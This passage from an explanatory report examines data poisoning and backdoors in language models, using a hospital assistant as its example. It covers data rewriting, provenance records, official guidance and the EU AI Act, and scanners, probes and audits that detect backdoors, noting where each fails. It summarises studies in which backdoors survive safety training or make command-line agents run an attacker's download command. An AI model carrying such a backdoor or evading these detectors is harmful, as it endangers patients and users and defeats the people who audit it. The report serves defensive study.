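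Halloran and Bhatt tested five attacks with triggers on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They also tested an attack without a trigger, in which 2 per cent of 5,000 examples trained the model to comply with harmful requests. The table gives averages over the four models. Success for the triggered attacks means the model didn't refuse, while for the other attack a separate model scored how harmful the answers were.

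| Treatment of the training data | Attacks with a trigger (%) | Attack without a trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 | 69.1 |
| Plain paraphrase | 41.0 | 61.9 |
| Rewriting for security and relevance | 42.9 | 44.4 |
| Rewriting to remove malicious intent | 40.2 | 59.8 |
| The same, with harmless texts as examples | 30.7 | 31.1 |

Plain paraphrasing achieved about three-quarters of the full method's reduction in triggered attacks, probably because the triggers were fixed words or phrases, which a paraphrase can change or delete. When attacks had no trigger, paraphrasing did little, and the harmless texts made a much larger difference.

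The full method still left a lot of harmful behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B. The model complied with 2.1 per cent of harmful requests before any poisoning and 72.0 per cent after the attack without a trigger. Rewriting the data reduced this to 33.4 per cent. Qwen2.5-1.5B recovered almost fully, complying with 30.7 per cent of harmful requests compared with 27.2 per cent before poisoning.

The method added a modest amount of time. On one processor, rewriting 800 examples took 1.13 minutes, and the total time for rewriting, training and testing rose from 4.68 to 6.48 minutes, an increase of 38.5 per cent. At the same speed, rewriting 100,000 examples of similar length would take a little over two hours. The researchers also rewrote a standard instruction-tuning dataset to test whether the method damages good data. Average scores on seven benchmarks were practically unchanged for two models and rose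 by about 0.7 and 1.5 points for the other two.

These tests suit the method in some ways, because half of the 800 training examples in the triggered attacks were poisoned and the harmful requests were ones a safety-minded rewriter can recognise. A wrong drug dose contains no malicious wording, so the rewriter would probably leave it in and might even make the sentence read better. Phantom Transfer is also hard to remove this way. When Draganov and colleagues reworded every answer, the preference weakened but survived.

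Rewriting could also introduce errors. Halloran and Bhatt limited each rewritten text to 256 tokens and asked for brevity, which wouldn't suit a long discharge letter. General benchmarks wouldn't show whether the rewriter had dropped a warning about kidney disease. If a hospital rewrote all its data, someone who poisoned the rewriting model could affect every example.

### What provenance records can prove

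Provenance controls record where data came from and what has happened to it since. They can expose tampering that no reader would notice, because they don't depend on finding anything suspicious in the text.

OWASP recommends dataset versioning, which keeps every earlier state of the data and a record of each change. If the hospital finds a wrong dose in its training file, it can look up when the dose changed and whose account changed it. OWASP's *Development-time threats* adds measures against insiders, such as watching for edits outside office hours, keeping training data in restricted-access areas, and having different people write, review and deploy the data that shapes an agent's behaviour.

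A digital signature uses the same kind of hash that protects lists of web images. After reviewing 5,000 answers, the hospital's pharmacist computes a hash of the file and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key signed this exact file. If someone later changes "5 mg" to "50 mg", the check fails.

Models need signatures as well, and signing the weights alone is not enough. OWASP notes that tampering with any of the other files that come with a model, including its settings and the code that runs it, can change its behaviour. OWASP also advises developers to record a fingerprint of the approved weights after training and check the model against it before deployment, which would reveal if someone had swapped the model in between.

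A bill of materials lists the components that went into a system. For the hospital's assistant, it could name the original checkpoint, any adapters, and the exact version of each dataset. OWASP suggests tools such as CycloneDX, which provides a standard format for these lists. The teacher model that wrote any synthetic examples would be worth including too, since Engels and Nanda found cases where changing the teacher removed a trait and deleting prompts didn't.

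A bill of materials is most useful after someone discovers an attack. According to Vechron, Hugging Face couldn't warn the people who had downloaded the poisoned dataset. A developer with a bill of materials could search for the dataset's name and find every model that used it.

These records show where a file came from and whether it has been altered, provided that the people who keep them are honest and nobody has stolen the signing key, but they can't show that the content is good. If a malicious freelancer writes a wrong dose and the vendor signs the file without noticing, the signature will be valid at every later stage. Likewise, if a model was already poisoned when the developer recorded its fingerprint, the poisoned model will match that fingerprint in later checks.

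### What official guidance and law require

OWASP's voluntary recommendations in its 2025 entry on poisoning include recording where data comes from, vetting vendors, filtering out anomalies, limiting the model's exposure to unverified data, and testing the model with simulated attacks. OWASP also advises developers to monitor the training loss, but this would reveal little about a small attack. If ten poisoned examples in 100,000 each have a loss of 5 and all the others have a loss of 1, the poisoned examples raise the average loss from 1 to only 1.0004.

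The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2025 taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, also describes defences but does not require them. It recommends that publishers of web datasets provide hashes and that developers check them. Its discussion of filtering warns that poisoned data can be very difficult to find in a large training set.

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, two other US agencies, and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published non-binding guidance called *AI Data Security*. It advises organisations to use reliable sources, track where data comes from, verify data with hashes and sign revisions. It also suggests asking suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. A certificate gives the buyer someone to hold responsible, but a supplier that has missed a poisoned example could sign it in good faith.

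The European Union's AI Act creates a legal duty to address data poisoning, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, they must have technical measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. The Article doesn't prescribe a filter or set a maximum error rate. Article 10 requires training data to be as free of errors as possible, so an accidental error, such as a wrong drug dose, could also matter legally.

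The duty falls on the provider, which could be the hospital if it develops the assistant and puts it into service under its own name. Whether the assistant is high-risk depends on its purpose. Software that recommends doses for individual patients may count as a medical device and fall under the strict rules, while a tool that only formats letters probably wouldn't.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 15 would apply from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Providers can check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to their system.

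## Can a poisoned model be detected and repaired after training?

A hospital that downloads a finished model usually can't see its training data, so it has to look for poison in the model itself. Malware scanners can find malicious code in the model's files, but they can't detect a backdoor, which exists only as a learned behaviour in the weights (Microsoft, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, 2026).

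### Why ordinary benchmarks miss a backdoor

A benchmark can expose a backdoor only if its questions contain the trigger. If the trigger appears in one of every 100,000 ordinary questions, a benchmark of 1,000 questions has about a 1 per cent chance of containing it. Even then, one wrong answer would lower the score by only 0.1 percentage points.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* compares poisoned and clean models that were otherwise trained the same way. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on five standard tests, and the clean model averaged 58.3 per cent. The researchers then trained them all to write computer commands. On ordinary requests, the poisoned agents wrote exactly the right command 11.5 per cent of the time, compared with 11.9 per cent for the clean agent, and never produced the attacker's command.

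Nobody can test every possible trigger, because a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 7.6 × 10²⁵ five-token strings. Detection methods therefore look for traces that poisoning leaves in the model.

### Reconstructing the trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that uses memorisation. Language models can often reproduce some of their training examples word for word, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. The scanner needs the model's files, but not its training data or any knowledge of the trigger.

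The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and has it continue the text under 510 different settings. It then collects strings that keep recurring in the output and cuts them into candidate triggers. Next, it puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and calculates a score, which in simplified form is

$$L = \gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}$$

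where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each part. A low score is suspicious. The first part measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the question, which is very little for a real trigger because the model handles it almost separately. The third part is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer improbable.

The second part is mainly the entropy of the next token, $H=-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which measures how uncertain the model is. If four tokens each have a probability of 25 per cent, the entropy is 1.39. If a trigger raises one to 97 per cent and lowers the others to 1 per cent each, the entropy drops to 0.17.

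Finally, the scanner tries the ten most suspicious candidates on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough. It flagged 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat a hostile sentence, and five of six with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20 per cent.

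The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that didn't resemble the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

The last step requires some idea of what the attacker wants. Bullwinkel and colleagues looked for near-identical answers in one case and ran a security checker on the code in the other. A hospital worried about wrong doses would need a test that recognises them.

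The method also assumes that the trigger is a fixed string. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran the published scanner on 18 models poisoned with a *PoisonForge*-style attack, in which a task such as writing a poem triggers the behaviour. The scanner flagged none of them, and their scores were no higher than those of clean models. The text it extracted from all 18 contained fragments of the attacker's content, so the models had memorised some of the poison, but there was no trigger string to reconstruct. The scanner also missed two of four models that had explicit triggers.

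A trigger based on meaning causes a similar problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a backdoor that responds to users who sound obsessed with a fictional series. Of 512 short texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor.

Knowing the bad behaviour in advance may not be enough to find a meaning-based trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for changes to a model's internal activity that would produce the behaviour, then tried to infer from those changes which situation normally causes it. This worked on simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark covering several kinds of attack, also found that some techniques could flag a poisoned model but none reliably uncovered the backdoor.

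### Reading a model's internal activity

Someone with access to the weights can also examine a model's activations. The simplest tool is a probe, which reduces the activations $h$ to a single number:

$$s = v \cdot h$$

The direction $v$ comes from examples of two kinds of behaviour, and a high score suggests the model is engaged in one of them. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic found in 2024 that simple classifiers like this could accurately separate normal from backdoored behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender rarely has. A probe might still be useful as an alarm on a running system, where a user or attacker would supply the trigger.

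*LLM Forensics* (2026) shows how much easier the job is when the trigger is known. It studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed string. Using sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into separate features, it found features that distinguished triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly. These features didn't necessarily control the change of language, but removing certain others did suppress it. A probe that detects the trigger very well may therefore not show how to repair the model.

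A method that needs no triggered prompts uses a second model for comparison. As *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* explains, the researchers train a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on harmless prompts. They then look for prompts on which the two still differ:

$$r(x)=\lVert h_{\text{suspect}}(x)-h_{\text{reference}}(x)\rVert$$

The clean model learns the suspect model's ordinary behaviour from the harmless prompts but cannot learn the hidden behaviour from them, so the difference should be largest on text related to the hidden behaviour. In the experiment with 512 texts, the one related to the backdoor had the second-largest difference, 7.4 standard deviations above the average. The texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers. The related text was a plain question about the series and wouldn't have triggered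 the backdoor, so an investigator would have had to search further from there.

An attacker can try to defeat these methods by training the backdoored model to match a clean model's activations on poisoned examples. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* includes backdoors trained this way. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues for inspecting the weights instead, because activation methods need examples of the anomaly and defenders seldom have any. But when Boisvert and colleagues applied that method to their poisoned agents, it also flagged nearly every clean task.

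### Auditing a model task by task

*Localize-and-Detect* is designed for poisoning without a trigger. The auditor must be able to query both the fine-tuned model and its base model, and needs a list of tasks that an attacker might have targeted, but doesn't need access to weights or training data. Sun and colleagues used 141 tasks with 4,229 prompts in total.

The first stage looks for the tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model most. The base model writes a continuation of up to 64 tokens for each prompt. Both models then read the same text, and at each position the auditor compares the probabilities they give to the next token, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

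$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i},\qquad m_i=\frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that the two models give to token $i$. The divergence is zero if the models agree completely and 0.69 if they have no likely tokens in common. If the base model splits its probability 90 to 10 between two words and the fine-tuned model splits it 50 to 50, the divergence is about 0.10. The auditor averages these values for each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

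Ordinary fine-tuning also changes a model, so a high average isn't evidence of poisoning. In the second stage, the auditor collects 90 responses per task from each model and searches for a string of one to six words that recurs in the fine-tuned model's responses but never appears in the base model's. If such a string occurs in at least 60 per cent of the responses, the auditor reports the model as poisoned and names the task and the suspicious content. The auditor also excludes strings that the model has copied from the prompts.

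The researchers tested the audit on 216 poisoned models, half based on Llama-3.1-8B and half on Qwen2.5-7B. Each model's training data had 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples among 1,000 clean ones. The attacks targeted short poems, long narratives or turns of dialogue.

| Result | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models | 108 | 108 |
| First stage shortlisted the right task | 73 | 81 |
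| Second stage detected poison when given the right task | 64 | 68 |
| Full audit reported the right task | 56 | 61 |
| Clean models flagged | 0 of 8 | 1 of 9 |

The full audit therefore caught 52 per cent of the poisoned Llama models and 56 per cent of the Qwen ones. Many of the attacks it missed hardly worked. Among the 53 Llama models that produced the attacker's content at least 60 per cent of the time, it caught 45. This is partly because the researchers used 60 per cent both to define a successful attack and as the threshold for detection. An attack that put a brand name in 40 per cent of discharge letters would count as unsuccessful, and the audit would probably miss it, but it would still be a serious problem for a hospital.

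The second stage did worst on long narratives. Even when given the right task, it detected only 5 of the 36 attacks, though only three of those attacks succeeded. It also missed two of the three successful attacks that put the word "Birds" into poems, because the base model writes about birds too.

In a larger set of 30 clean models, the audit flagged one. Among another 48, each trained on a different task, it flagged one or two, depending on which responses it sampled. The recurring false alarms came from phrases the models had learned in ordinary training, such as "make sure" in dialogue summaries. If a hospital audited 100 models and one was poisoned, it could expect about three false alarms and a roughly even chance of catching the poisoned model. But the audit shows the suspicious string, so a reviewer could dismiss a false alarm like "make sure" in seconds.

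The audit's results depend heavily on its list of tasks. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, the audit classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. Testing all 141 tasks in the second stage didn't solve this, because it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. Rewording the instructions reduced the number of correct reports from 55 to 34, partly because the attacks became weaker. The audit was also less accurate when the clean training data covered more tasks. It found the right task in eight of 12 poisoned models when the data covered 20 tasks, but in at most two when it covered 40 or 100. Extending the shortlist from three tasks to ten brought the number back to eight, but took about three times as much computation.

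Access to the models' internal activity didn't improve the first stage. Comparing the final layer's values in the two models put the right task in the top three for only 25 of the 108 Llama models, compared with 73 for the method based on next-token probabilities. Internal signals found the right task every time if the auditor also had clean models fine-tuned on that task, but one of these signals also ranked the task first in clean models, because it detected training on the task whether or not the data was poisoned.

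This audit is better at detecting an advertisement in every discharge letter than a wrong dose for one rare drug. The wrong dose might appear in only one letter in a thousand, far below any workable threshold, so the audit would miss it unless the auditor thought to include that drug as a separate task.

### Does clean training remove a backdoor?

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave models backdoors and then tried to train them away. One backdoor made the model produce a hostile sentence when the prompt indicated that it was in public use. The other made it insert security flaws into code when the prompt gave a certain year. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the backdoors resisted supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which exposes a model to inputs meant to provoke the bad behaviour. Adversarial training made the backdoors harder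 to detect. The experiment showed that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but the researchers had installed these backdoors through fine-tuning that they fully controlled.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* studies an attacker who can only put text on the web. In October 2026 its researchers reported training Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into command-line agents, first through instruction tuning, then preference training with DPO, and finally reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The backdoor made the agent write a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server.

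One trigger was a rare character string, which an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could come up in ordinary work at that company. After all the clean training, attacks using the second trigger succeeded 92.7 per cent of the time on the 4-billion-parameter agent.

For that figure, the researchers drew 32 responses to each request and counted a success if any contained the command, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported and the paper confirms. The paper also gives the share of single responses that contained the command.

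| Trigger | Parameters (billions) | At least one of 32 responses (%) | Single response (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 | 13.1 | 0.7 |
| File path | 1.7 | 51.9 | 10.9 |
| File path | 4 | 92.7 | 50.9 |
| Rare string | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Rare string | 1.7 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Rare string | 4 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

Counting any of 32 responses can make a weak backdoor look strong. If an agent has a 5 per cent chance of writing the command each time, the chance that it does so at least once in 32 independent attempts is

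$$1-(1-0.05)^{32}\approx 0.81$$

The researchers defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable for an attacker with thousands of potential victims. But most other success rates in the literature are for single attempts, and the comparable figure here is 50.9 per cent. The agent is still dangerous at that rate, since it would write the command about half the times it encountered the trigger.

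The clean training barely weakened the file-path backdoor. Instruction tuning, the first clean stage, raised the largest model's single-response rate from 3.8 per cent to 48.7, probably because the model had not learned the conversation format before then. The rate was 48.3 per cent after preference training and 50.9 after reinforcement learning.

The attack's success depended heavily on the form of the poisoned documents. When they showed an assistant responding to the trigger with the command, the success rate by the 32-response measure was 3.2 per cent. The 92.7 per cent rate came from documents that stated the connection in ordinary prose, as if it were a technical fact. The researchers suggest that later training easily overwrites an imitated response but doesn't correct a false belief that the training never addresses.

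Success rates also rose with size at every step, but varied a lot between training runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the 32-response rate with the file-path trigger ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent over three runs.

The attack took roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than most fine-tuning attacks. With 2,500 documents and the rare-string trigger, the success rate on the largest model was 1.4 per cent by the 32-response measure and 0.07 per cent for single responses. The attack never worked with 250 documents, although that number was enough to make Souly and colleagues' models write gibberish.

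Souly and colleagues found that backdoors can fade when a model continues training on clean text. They took a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, and continued pre-training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate started near 100 per cent and slowly declined. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, but they tested only three mixtures and drew no general rule. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive instruction tuning or preference training.

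The two results can both be right. Souly and colleagues gave the model all its poison in a short burst, so all the training that followed could gradually remove the behaviour. In the agent study, the poison was scattered throughout pre-training, so the backdoor had formed despite constant exposure to clean text. The later clean data taught the agent a new format and new skills, and little of it contradicted the backdoor.

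Fine-tuning may also remove a backdoor more effectively when the clean data contradicts it. Sanderson and colleagues nearly eliminated their backdoor with clean preference data that trained models to refuse harmful requests, the opposite of what the backdoor did. For a hospital, training on good letters about blood thinners should do more to correct a wrong dose than training on a larger number of letters about other subjects. But the hospital would need to know which behaviour to correct, and without the trigger it couldn't measure whether the correction had worked.

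### Steering a model away from its backdoor

Activation steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model is running. It adds a multiple of a chosen direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength and direction of the push. If $v$ represented the backdoored behaviour, pushing in the opposite direction might suppress it, and the operator could stop pushing at any time.

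In *Ghost Hunt*, published on 24 November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about the more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face whose names indicate that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Individuals upload most of them, and all have altered weights, so a backdoor could easily go unnoticed among the other changes.

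Harabor and colleagues built a steering direction from six questions that Anthropic had used for its probes. Steering along it worked no better than steering in random directions. No single intervention switched off the backdoor in a whole family of models without also breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but they point out that a user wouldn't know the trigger. This fits the finding in *LLM Forensics* that the features that detect a trigger may not control what the model does next.

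Researchers have found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. A steered model might still choose the right answers on a pharmacology test but write muddled discharge letters, so a hospital would also have to read samples of its writing.

### Repairing the model or starting again

Instead of repairing a poisoned model, a developer can discard its weights, return to an earlier checkpoint and fine-tune again. If the poison entered during fine-tuning, this removes the backdoor completely, because the new model inherits none of the poisoned weight changes. The developer can do this without knowing the trigger, but has to find and remove the poisoned examples or replace the whole dataset, since fine-tuning on the same data would put the backdoor back.

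Training a replacement for a poisoned model is often practical. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pre-training the largest model took four and a half days on 16 high-end processors, or about 1,730 processor-hours. The three later stages together took about 100. A hospital that fine-tunes an existing model on a few thousand letters would need much less. Bullwinkel and colleagues say removal methods that involve retraining take too much computation to use at scale, but they are referring to large public collections of models, and a hospital may have only one to replace.

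Fine-tuning again from the original checkpoint fails if the checkpoint is itself poisoned. The agent study is direct evidence, because the backdoor survived later training on entirely clean data. A hospital can't repeat the pre-training of a large commercial model, so it would then have to switch to a checkpoint from another developer.

Repair makes more sense when the hospital has no clean copy of its data, or when it has to keep the system running while it prepares a replacement. If a scanner has recovered a working trigger, the hospital can at least use it to check the repair. It should also test variations of the trigger, since part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor.

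Keeping the original checkpoint also makes problems easier to detect. Sun and colleagues could audit a fine-tuned model only by comparing it with its base version. A hospital that pays a vendor for a fine-tuned model should therefore ask which base model the vendor used and store a copy of it.
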